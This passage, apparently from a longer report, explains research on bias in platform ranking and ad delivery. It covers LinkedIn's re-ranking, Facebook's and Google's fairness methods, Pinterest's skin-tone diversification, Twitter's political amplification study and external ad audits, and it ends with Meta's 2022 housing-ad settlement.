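Published A/B results are a selected sample. The company designs the test, picks the metrics, decides whether to publish and often withholds the absolute figures. It also tends to launch a change only if engagement and revenue don't fall. A fairness fix that cost 3% of revenue would probably never reach most users, and its engineers would have little reason to write a paper about it. Published tests that show no loss of engagement or revenue are good evidence that such fixes exist, but weak evidence of how common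 they are.

### Re-ranking in LinkedIn Recruiter

Companies use LinkedIn Recruiter to search the site's members for job candidates. A model scores the members who match a search, and the site lists them by score. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a re-ranking step that LinkedIn added after the scoring. The step calculates the gender mix of everyone who matches the search and reorders the list to stay close to that mix from the top down.

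If a share p of the matching candidates belongs to a group, the first k results must include at least p × k members of that group, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The DetGreedy algorithm fills one position at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate among the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

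Suppose six men (M1 to M6) and four women (W1 to W4) match a search, numbered by score within each group.

| Position | Order by score | Minimum number of women so far | Re-ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 0 | M1 |
| 2 | M2 | 0 | M2 |
| 3 | M3 | 1 | W1 |
| 4 | M4 | 1 | M3 |
| 5 | W1 | 2 | W2 |
| 6 | M5 | 2 | M4 |
| 7 | M6 | 2 | M5 |
| 8 | W2 | 3 | W3 |
| 9 | W3 | 3 | M6 |
| 10 | W4 | 4 | W4 |

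At position 3, 40% of three is 1.2, so the list must include a woman, and W1 moves up from fifth place. A recruiter who reads five profiles now sees two women instead of one. But each woman appears at the last position the rule allows, because the next man always has a higher score. Under the same rule, a group that makes up 20% of the candidates could have nobody in the first four places.

LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got the re-ranked results.

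| | Old ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |
| Messages that candidates accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

MinSkew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the worse-represented gender's share of the top results to its share of all matching candidates. A value of −0.259 means that the worse-represented gender had about 77% of its expected share, and −0.011 means about 99%.

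The first two rows mostly confirm that the software worked, because DetGreedy enforces the same rule that defines a representative search. The message counts are more informative. Recruiters contacted about as many people as before and got about as many positive replies, so LinkedIn extended the change to every Recruiter user. But the counts aren't split by gender, so they don't show whether women received more messages, let alone more jobs.

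Geyik and colleagues preferred re-ranking to retraining because it works with any model. It can also run last, after other rules have removed people such as the recruiter's own colleagues. DetGreedy isn't reliable for four or more groups, because two groups can need the same position to meet their minimums. That would matter for race, or for gender combined with age. The paper offers another algorithm that always meets the minimums but follows the order of the scores less closely.

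Re-ranking also reorders only the candidates who match a search. MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that men list more skills than women do, including skills in which they are less proficient. A woman who leaves a skill off her profile may be missing from the results of a search that requires it, and re-ranking can't add her.

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable picture of Recruiter. The researchers ran identical searches on five consecutive days and inferred candidates' gender and race. In many searches, minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results. Some groups' positions also changed more than others' from day to day, which could hurt candidates when a recruiter returns to a search.

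Rounding could explain a shortage in the first few places, as it does for the women in the example. It can't explain much of the gender disparity that the auditors found across the first 100 results, because a group loses less than one place to rounding over a list that long. Wrong guesses about gender may have distorted the results, and LinkedIn may have changed its algorithm since 2019. Behzad and colleagues had to base their account of the system on LinkedIn's older publications.

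### LinkedIn's framework for deciding what to fix

By 2023, LinkedIn had separated this kind of re-ranking from correcting biased models. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) summarises the company's approach as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Equal treatment requires a model's predictions to be as good for one group as for another. Product equity covers features and design changes that aim to improve a group's outcomes.

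Their example is a search that returns 80 men and 20 women for a job in which gender is irrelevant. If women make up 20% of qualified people, the result is consistent with equal treatment. Someone concerned with equity would ask whether women had faced barriers to qualifying or whether the requirements were too narrow, and might want the search to return more than 20 women. LinkedIn normally handles such concerns in the product instead of the model, for example with "diversity nudges" that alert recruiters when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). Behzad and colleagues saw none in their searches.

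LinkedIn's standard is predictive parity when a model hands out something scarce, such as a place in a recruiter's results. LinkedIn applies the term to scores, so it means the same as calibration. The standard matches that of LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, and gives engineers a default, so they don't have to settle a social question without knowing enough about the product. When nothing is scarce, as when members browse job recommendations, LinkedIn requires a minimum quality of service for every group.

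If a model fails the standard, engineers must justify any use of demographic data to correct it:

1. They look for the root cause, such as missing data or a feature with no good reason to be in the model.
2. They try fixes that don't use demographic data, such as better training data or new features.
3. If those fail, they may use demographic data, but as sparingly as possible. LinkedIn prefers to adjust finished scores because it is easier to see what such a change does.
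4. They run experiments to look for side effects, and launch the fix only if its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.
5. They stop at equal treatment. Any further help for a group belongs to the product teams, partly because a model can drift over time and because the legal and social context can change.

LinkedIn applied these steps to People Also Viewed, which recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Women with a given score formed connections more often than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The recommended members were 55% men and 45% women, which ruled out a serious shortage of data on women. The engineers also found no features in the model that they couldn't justify using. They then tried several fixes offline.

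| Fix | Uses gender when scoring | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3% |
| Large set of new features | No | 13.1% |
| Best automated selection of features | No | 10.7% |
| Gender added as a feature | Yes | 2.8% |
| Scores recalibrated by gender | Yes | 0% |

In the live test, recalibration narrowed the gap and increased profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, by 2%. The increase makes sense because the old scores were wrong, and correcting them ranked women whom viewers wanted to connect with higher.

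Greater visibility could also have brought women more unwanted contact. Women in the group with the fix accepted 23.4% of connection requests, compared with 20.3% in the group without it. They replied to 30.6% of messages, compared with 31.3%, and reported 46 requests per million, compared with 47. LinkedIn concluded that there were no harmful side effects, but these rates don't show whether women received more unwanted contact in total. If women received 10% more requests, for example, reports would rise by about 8% despite the lower rate.

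Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note another weakness of the experiment in a footnote. LinkedIn randomised the viewers, so the same woman could appear to some people with the new scores and to others with the old ones. If the extra attention led her to ignore messages from everyone, replies would fall in both groups of viewers, and comparing the groups would miss part of the harm. This problem, called interference, affects most experiments on products that connect people.

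They also admit that equal treatment may only "maintain the status quo" and could even harm under-represented groups, and they call accepting this a "conscious choice". If members of a group have rarely used the site, a model that satisfies predictive parity may give them low scores, even if some of them are highly qualified. A feedback loop then keeps them from being shown. As a remedy, they propose exploration, in which the site would use perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but about whom it has too little data. They give a hypothetical example in which recommendations go from 75% men to 65%.

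### Facebook's split between policy and error

Facebook, now Meta, also wanted to stop engineers from settling questions of values by choosing a formula. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) divides fairness into three levels. For a system that removes bullying, the product level covers how to weigh the interests of people who post against those of people who read. The policy level covers what the rules forbid and whom they protect. The implementation level covers whether reviewers and models apply those choices correctly. Retraining the model won't fix a rule that is too narrow, so that problem should go to the people who write the rules.

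For implementation, the paper recommends comparing "implied thresholds". This is the probability that a post breaks the rules at the point where the system starts removing posts. If leaving up a bad post is c times as costly as removing a harmless one, the total cost is lowest when

threshold = 1 / (1 + c)

When leaving up a post that breaks the rules is four times as bad as wrongly removing one that doesn't, c is 4 and the system should remove posts with at least a 20% chance of breaking the rules. When wrongful removal is ten times as bad, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so if each kind of error does as much harm in one group as in the other, both groups should have the same threshold, even if one breaks the rules more often.

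Bakalar and colleagues accept the unequal error rates that equal thresholds usually produce, because equalising them would typically mean being more lenient towards the group that posts more bullying, as if its bullying did less harm. They also object that error rates depend on how many easy cases a group posts. In the earlier moderation example, the classifier wrongly removed 100 of group A's 500 harmless posts. If the group also posted 1,500 birthday greetings, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 5%, although the system would treat doubtful posts as before. Abusers could exploit this by posting a lot of obvious abuse that the system easily catches. This would lower their group's false negative rate and force a system that equalises those rates to tolerate more of their other posts.

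For human reviewers, who don't give scores, the paper estimates the threshold from their mistakes. It assumes that the evidence a reviewer perceives follows one bell curve for harmless posts and another, equally wide, for posts that break the rules. The reviewer's two error rates then give a cut-off, t, and the distance between the curves, d. With a base rate of p,

c = (1−p)/p × exp(d²/2 − t × d)

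If human reviewers had made the decisions in the moderation example, their implied thresholds would be 50% for group A and about 40% for group B. By Facebook's measure, they were stricter with group B, because they removed its posts on weaker evidence. By the false positive rate, they were stricter with group A, whose rate was four times as high. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each used only one of these measures.

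Bakalar and colleagues report no live results, so their paper doesn't show how the methods affect engagement. In a summary for general readers, Facebook (2021) said that its Responsible AI team had used these and other methods on an "initial set" of systems, but didn't name the systems. Bakalar and colleagues are also wary of adding fairness penalties to training, because a penalty can hide the cause of a problem and make the model worse.

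### Google's penalty for unfair rankings

Google used this kind of training penalty on a live recommender system. Beutel and colleagues had found that, in this system, items outside a small subgroup had a 35.6% advantage in pairwise accuracy over items in it. Google knew which group an item belonged to for only a small percentage of items, so it could not use re-ranking but could still apply a penalty during training.

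The penalty uses the pairs of items that Google had shown in random order. For each pair, the engineers take two numbers:

- A is the clicked item's score minus the other item's score.
- B is 1 if the clicked item comes from the subgroup and the other doesn't, and −1 if it is the other way round.

They add the absolute correlation between A and B to the training loss. If the model tends to score clicked items well above the alternative only when those items come from outside the subgroup, the correlation is negative and the penalty is large. If group membership makes no difference to the scores, the penalty is close to zero.

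With the penalty, the 35.6% advantage fell to 2.6%, partly because accuracy fell for clicked items outside the subgroup. Beutel and colleagues found this drop less worrying than it sounds, because accuracy for those items fell only to about its level in comparisons between two items from outside the subgroup. This suggests that the old model had been using group membership as a shortcut. But the new model also ranked subgroup items above the others more often than their click rates alone would justify.

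The paper reports that overall engagement didn't change in "most" of the live experiments. This is reassuring for Google's revenue, but it is weak evidence about how much engagement platforms generally lose by improving fairness, because the subgroup made up only about 0.2% of items. If it also accounted for 0.2% of engagement, halving that engagement would reduce the total by only 0.1%. The paper doesn't report what happened in the remaining experiments or identify the product or the subgroup.

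### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest made a much more visible change by widening the range of skin tones in its fashion and beauty results, as Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) describe in *Representation Online Matters*. A computer-vision model estimates the skin tone in each picture. The main metric is the share of requests whose top results include every range of skin tones.

Pinterest's first method, round robin, takes the best picture from each range in turn. It ignores how much less useful the next range's best picture might be, so Pinterest later adopted a determinantal point process (DPP), which balances usefulness against variety. A DPP builds the list one picture at a time, each time choosing the picture with the highest value of

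2θu + log det(S)

Here u is the picture's predicted usefulness, θ is the weight engineers give it, and S is a table of pairwise similarities among the candidate picture and those already chosen. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant, det(S), is 1 − s². Once the first picture is chosen, a second with the same skin tone and a similarity of 0.9 gets −1.66 from the last term, while one with a different skin tone and a similarity of 0.1 gets −0.01. If θ is 2, the picture with the same skin tone is chosen only if its usefulness is at least 0.41 higher. If θ is 10, a lead of 0.08 is enough.

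The table shows some of Pinterest's A/B tests, which ran for at least three weeks with hundreds of thousands to a few million users in each group.

| Test | Change | Diversity metric | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, October 2020 | Round robin instead of no diversification | +250% | Up |
| Related products, September to November 2020 | Round robin instead of no diversification | +270% | No change |
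| New users' home feed, September 2021 | Round robin instead of no diversification | +650% | No change |
| Related products, March and April 2022 | DPP instead of round robin | Small fall | Clicks and saves up more than 5%, share of users buying up 1.3% |
| Search, August 2022 | More varied pictures passed to the ranking stage | +14% | Up |

Pinterest published only relative changes, but these still limit how diverse the old results could have been. The metric can't exceed 100%, so a 250% rise means that at most 29% of the searches had previously shown every range. For new users' home feeds, the figure was at most 13%. Silva and colleagues infer that the old systems weren't making the best available trade-off, since Pinterest could increase diversity without losing engagement.

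The 2022 test on related products is the clearest sign of a trade-off among these experiments. Pinterest gave up a little diversity, gained clicks and purchases, and then made the new version the default for everyone. Strict rotation therefore seems to have produced fewer clicks and purchases than a milder method, although it had caused no measurable loss compared with no diversification. Some of the gain may instead have come from the DPP being a better algorithm.

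All these figures describe the people in the pictures. Pinterest doesn't predict its users' ethnicity, so the tests can't show whether the benefits went to users who had rarely seen people like themselves.

### Political amplification on Twitter

Twitter's largest published experiment measured a bias but did not try to correct it. When the company began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. Between April and August 2020, they tracked posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

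An amplification of 0% means users of both timelines were equally likely to see a party's posts, and 100% means users of the ranked timeline were twice as likely to see them. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The difference was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

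Among individual politicians, however, amplification had no significant association with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 10 people on the old timeline and 20 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If their audiences never overlap, the party's reach also doubles, from 20 people to 40. But if their audiences overlap only on the ranked timeline, where both reach the same 20 people, the party's reach stays at 20.

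This experiment also had interference, because people on the old timeline saw posts that users of the ranked one had shared. Huszár and colleagues think this shrank the measured differences, so the true effects were probably larger. They didn't establish why ranking favoured the right, but they suggest that parties may use Twitter differently.

Whether the difference is unfair depends partly on whether the old timeline is a reasonable baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which later compared the two timelines, found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological one, which is more open to accounts that flood it with posts. A chronological feed also favours some accounts over others, so a departure from it isn't automatically a bias. Huszár and colleagues reported nothing about engagement or revenue, and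 their result was unflattering to Twitter, so platforms don't always select good news to publish.

### Which programmes still run

None of these companies seems to have published new A/B results from these programmes in 2025 or 2026. Meta's ad system is a separate case because a legal settlement required the company to change it and report on the results.

LinkedIn still tests for bias in some form. After users complained in 2025 that its feed favoured men, the company said it used demographic data only for testing, such as checking whether posts from different creators "compete on equal footing", according to TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* PPC Land reports that in March 2026 LinkedIn described a feed rebuilt around large language models, so earlier tests of the feed may no longer apply. It is unclear whether Recruiter still uses the 2019 algorithm.

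Pinterest's last reported test ended in March 2023, when diversification was part of its standard search and product recommendations. Outsiders can't check whether the work continues at Google and Facebook, because neither company named the systems involved.

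## Outside audits of ads and feeds

Outsiders can test a platform by buying ads, although they can't randomly give its users different versions of its software. The advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform decides which of those people see the ad, a step called ad delivery. The platform then reports roughly who saw it. Much of the best outside evidence of bias on large platforms comes from these reports.

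### Why one ad isn't enough

Whenever a user could see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook also considers its estimates of how likely people are to respond to the ad and how relevant it is to that user.

Small differences in these predictions can have large effects. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.8 cents for everyone, the employer's ad wins every auction for men and none for women.

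But an ad can also reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to such predictions. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, examined an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because younger women are in demand among advertisers and cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. An ad may also reach more men because more of them happen to be online that day.

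### The paired-ad method

Ali and colleagues dealt with these other explanations by running ads together and comparing them:

1. The auditor chooses one audience for two ads, often by uploading a list of people.
2. Both ads get the same budget, bidding settings and objective (such as clicks), and they start at the same time.
3. Only the content differs. One ad might offer work as a lumberjack and the other as a cashier.
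4. The platform reports how many people saw each ad, broken down by gender or location.
5. The auditor compares the two audiences.

Rival advertisers and the mix of people online affect both ads equally, so if one ad's audience is 60% men and the other's is 40%, the platform's delivery system has responded to something in the ads. If both audiences are 60% men, the pair gives no evidence that the platform treats the ads' content differently.

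To check that chance doesn't explain the difference, auditors calculate

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1−s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are a group's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audiences' sizes, and s is the group's share of both combined. If 1,500 people see each ad, and 52% of one audience and 44% of the other are Black, Z is about 4.4. Auditors usually treat anything above 1.96 as statistically significant.

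Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used location to infer it. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each person's race and address. An auditor can upload a list of only Black voters from around Raleigh and only white voters from around Charlotte. If the platform reports 300 viewers in Raleigh and 200 in Charlotte, 60% of the audience was Black. About 10% of the ads in the 2019 study reached people outside the chosen areas, and the researchers could not infer the race of those viewers.

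If the test audience consists of Black voters from Raleigh and white voters from Charlotte, an ad that people in Raleigh happen to like more might seem to favour Black users. Auditors therefore repeat the test with white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte. A preference in Raleigh would now make the ad seem to favour white users, whereas a real racial skew would still favour the same race. The voter file records race, so auditors avoid the errors of guessing it from surnames.

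### Facebook in 2019

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 running hundreds of ads. They gave an ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics the same target audience, but the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were over 75% men on average, and those who saw the cosmetics ad were over 90% women.

The picture caused most of this difference. When the ads had only a web link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding text and a headline changed little, but adding the picture changed the share of men to 91% for bodybuilding and 5% for cosmetics. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

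The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while software could still read the image. Ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests still reached more men than those with stereotypically female ones. When the target audience was all US adults, men made up about 58% and 44% of the people reached, respectively. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and using the result to choose the audience.

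The same happened with job ads. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Housing ads aimed at a target audience that was half Black and half white reached audiences that were between 51% and 72% Black. A generic ad that linked to Google, run at the same time, reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, so the housing ads at 51% differed most from an ordinary ad. An auditor who compared the results only with the target audience could easily have picked out the ads at 72% instead.

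### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could defend the lumberjack result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work, since US employment law allows preferences based on genuine job requirements. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) largely ruled out that defence by pairing similar jobs at employers whose workforces differ. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women.

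The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. The last two columns give the number of runs with a statistically significant gender difference.

| Job | Employers compared | Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | A car dealer and a jeweller | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

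On Facebook, gender differences in who saw the ads reflected those in the companies' existing workforces. For example, more women saw the Netflix ad than the Nvidia ad, and women hold a larger share of technical jobs at Netflix than at Nvidia. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2019 study but not this one, told MIT Technology Review in *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that some people could argue that selling cars takes different qualifications from selling jewellery, but he considered the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible.

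Advertisers can ask Facebook to find people likely to respond or just to reach as many people as possible. The main tests used the first option, so Facebook could have blamed the gaps on the advertiser's choice. The gaps shrank with the second option, but at least two of the three runs for each job still had a significant difference.

The LinkedIn result favors the company but doesn't prove that its ad delivery was neutral. One significant result in nine is weak evidence of bias, because nine tests of a neutral system have about a 37% chance of producing at least one. But the tests could also have missed a moderate skew. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers had to infer it from counties, and LinkedIn hides counties where two or fewer people saw an ad. As a result, they couldn't infer gender for 31% to 44% of viewers in the runs they tabulate. In one of those runs, women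 made up 54% of the identifiable audience for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. This 5-point gap matches the pattern on Facebook, but with so few viewers, a gap had to be about 6.5 points to be significant.

### Ads for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public colleges, choosing schools that offered online degrees and, in most cases, admitted at least half of their applicants. The ads used matching text and a logo or campus photo.

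The researchers tested ads for three pairs of colleges, each on an original and a flipped audience. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used pictures like those in the colleges' own ads, which more often showed Black students at the for-profit colleges and white students at the public ones. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, it rose from 7 to 11 points. The 11-point gap combines the effect of the colleges' choice of picture with Meta's response to it.

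Seeing ads for for-profit colleges more often may be harmful, because students at these colleges have higher loan default rates and lower earnings than comparable students elsewhere. The researchers also tested ads for three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Each ad reached a larger share of Black users than the ad for the public college it was paired with, and two of the differences were significant.

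Meta could reply that its system responds to real interest, since a college's name means more to some users than to others. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college or ties to its alumni could play a part. They reduced this effect by avoiding elite colleges and advertising away from the colleges' own locations, but they couldn't remove it. Their legal argument doesn't depend on the cause, because under disparate impact doctrine, a significant difference in outcomes puts the burden on the platform to justify it. By the time of their study, Meta had changed how it delivered housing ads under a legal settlement and had voluntarily extended the change to job and credit ads, but not to education ads.

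### Job ads in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness posted real job ads on Facebook in the UK in 2021. The people who saw the ads were 96% men for the mechanic job, 75% men for the pilot job, 95% women for the nursery nurse job and 77% women for the psychologist job. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes a later round in which the group's only instructions to Facebook were to show the ads to adults in a given country and to aim for clicks.

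The news site Ekklesia reported Global Witness's combined 2023 results for France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. Men were 91% of the people who saw the mechanic ad, and women were 79% of those who saw the preschool teacher ad. In the Netherlands, women were 97% of those who saw an ad for a receptionist. Meta replied that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this doesn't address the results, because Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads that way.

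These tests don't control for qualifications or interest, so they are weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination than the Domino's and Instacart pair. They are still strong evidence of a skew, because neither the mix of people online nor the price of reaching women could plausibly make one ad's audience 4% women and another's 95%.

Global Witness also found that only 3% of the people who saw an ad for jobs at Facebook were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's UK users. Facebook may have aimed the ad at younger people, so the gap could come from targeting, delivery or both.

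Dutch and French equality bodies ruled against Meta in 2025 on complaints that followed the ad tests. The Dutch body noted that Meta's Irish company had acknowledged that gender can be part of the algorithm, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The ad tests could not provide this evidence. Meta rejected the French ruling, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

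### Audits of working campaigns

Researchers have since used ad audits to test remedies. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's new system to measure its effect. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that wanted its Google Search ads for small-business help to reach men and women equally.

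The agency ran two Google ad campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. Men accounted for 55% of the views with a known gender in the campaign set to maximise clicks, and 48.6% in the one set to maximise useful actions on the agency's website. The second campaign had no consistent skew from week to week. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, so maximising clicks may explain its skew, but Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate the cause. Without a second ad for comparison, they also couldn't rule out that men searched for business terms more often.

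The researchers then targeted men and women separately, splitting the budget equally. Men's share in the clicks campaign fell from 55% to 52.2%. It stayed above 50% because the same money bought fewer views from women. This approach also excluded everyone whose gender Google couldn't infer. When the researchers added those people back, costs fell, but men's share was 54.7%. With a margin of error of about 1.4 points, that is too close to the original 55% to count as an improvement.

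### Women who changed their gender on LinkedIn

Some users have tried to test LinkedIn's feed by changing their profiles. In November 2025, women who suspected the site of showing their posts to fewer people changed their listed gender to male. TechCrunch reported that views of one founder's posts, Marilynn Joyner's, rose 238% within a day. Another woman changed both her listed gender and her name, from Michelle to Michael, and began writing more directly. Her views rose 200%.

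The campaign had started when two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to post the same content as they did. The women had more than 150,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one of the men reached 10,408 with the same text.

LinkedIn replied that it doesn't use age, race or gender as a signal when deciding how visible a post is, and that unequal reach in a side-by-side comparison doesn't automatically imply bias.

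The reported rises are weak evidence because reach varies so much from post to post. Suppose a member's reach at least doubles by chance in one week out of ten. If 500 women change their listed gender, about 50 will see their reach at least double that week by chance, and they have more reason to post about it than the other 450. Women who switched after a bad month would tend to see some recovery anyway. Michelle changed her writing style along with her name, so any real effect on her reach could have come from the style.

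LinkedIn's denial doesn't settle the question either, because a model that never receives a member's gender can still respond to proxies such as first names, phrasing and the kinds of people who engaged with earlier posts. LinkedIn's own People Also Viewed model underrated women without using gender.

If LinkedIn's account is accurate and the feed is biased only through proxies, changing the gender field alone should make no difference, while changing a name or writing style might. A controlled trial could test this. Several hundred women would prepare posts in advance, and a random half would change only their listed gender. A separate trial would test names. Everyone would publish on the same schedule, and the researchers would include every participant in the results, even those whose reach fell. LinkedIn could test the effect of names more easily by scoring the same posts twice with different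 names attached.

### Political content on X

Twitter's own experiment found that in 2020 its ranked timeline usually amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Since Twitter became X, outsiders have tested the feed without the company's help.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and showed fewer posts from traditional news media. People who switched to it became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people had started following conservative activists while using the ranked feed,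 and posts from those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too.

Another approach uses automated accounts instead of volunteers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes how researchers design a user profile and a sequence of actions, have bots or people carry them out, and record what the platform recommends. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 US election campaign for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), and found that the default feed for new accounts leaned right. Automated accounts let researchers control exactly what information the platform has about a user, but they don't behave quite like people, and the platform may show new accounts different content than it shows long-standing members.

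Outsiders can also change a feed themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X for 1,256 volunteers over ten days. Moving hostile political posts up or down shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured how a different ranking would affect users, but did not test whether X's own ranking favours a party.

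None of these studies can show why X's feed leaned right. Its model may have learned that conservative posts got more replies, the company may have boosted certain accounts, or conservatives may have posted more content that any engagement-based ranking promotes.

### What outsiders can't see

Ad audits also rarely reveal why a skew occurs. Facebook's delivery model might have shown the Domino's ad to more men because it used gender directly, because it had learned from past clicks that people who resemble Domino's existing customers or staff respond to the company's ads, or because it reacted to the logo. All three would produce the same totals in the advertiser's report, but they would need different fixes. For example, removing gender from the model would do little if the model relied on past clicks. The transparent pictures are a rare case in which outsiders identified part of the mechanism,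 and even then Ali and colleagues couldn't say how the image classifier worked.

Auditors also can't calculate most of the usual fairness metrics. To test equal opportunity, for example, they would need to know which users were qualified for a job and whether each one saw the ad, not just the totals. The method for measuring differences by race depends on public voter records that list race, which few places have. Test accounts take a lot of work to create, and most platforms' rules forbid them.

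Imana and colleagues' audit of job ads took several months to prepare and cost close to $5,000, and repeating it after each change to a platform's software would cost about as much again in ads. The researchers suggest that platforms give auditors discounts and publish more detailed breakdowns, with carefully measured random noise added to protect users' privacy. They also see a risk that advertisers would pose as auditors to get cheaper ads or better data. They think the law may have to require platforms to make audits easier, since platforms have little incentive to do so and have sometimes blocked researchers.

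## Meta's court-supervised change to ad delivery

Meta has published the design of a system meant to reduce bias in ad delivery, and outsiders have tested it on live ads. Few other fixes on large platforms have evidence from both the company and outsiders. The system came out of a legal case that began in August 2018, when an official at HUD, the US housing department, filed a housing discrimination complaint against Facebook under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered the options advertisers used to choose an audience and the software that decided who in that audience saw an ad.

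The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. A court approved it on 27 June. Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company had to:

- build a system that reduces differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it
- stop offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers
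- keep earlier limits on targeting, so that housing advertisers couldn't select people by traits related to protected groups
- report every four months to an outside reviewer, which Meta would propose and pay, subject to the government's consent
- pay a penalty of $115,054.

The penalty was the most the Act then allowed but trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the threat of a trial probably mattered more. The settlement would lapse unless the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department had warned that it would proceed with the lawsuit if Meta's changes fell short. They agreed on targets in January 2023, which kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026. In return, the government promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during that time.

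Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads that month. The company extended it to US employment and credit ads in October, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

### How the system measures a skew

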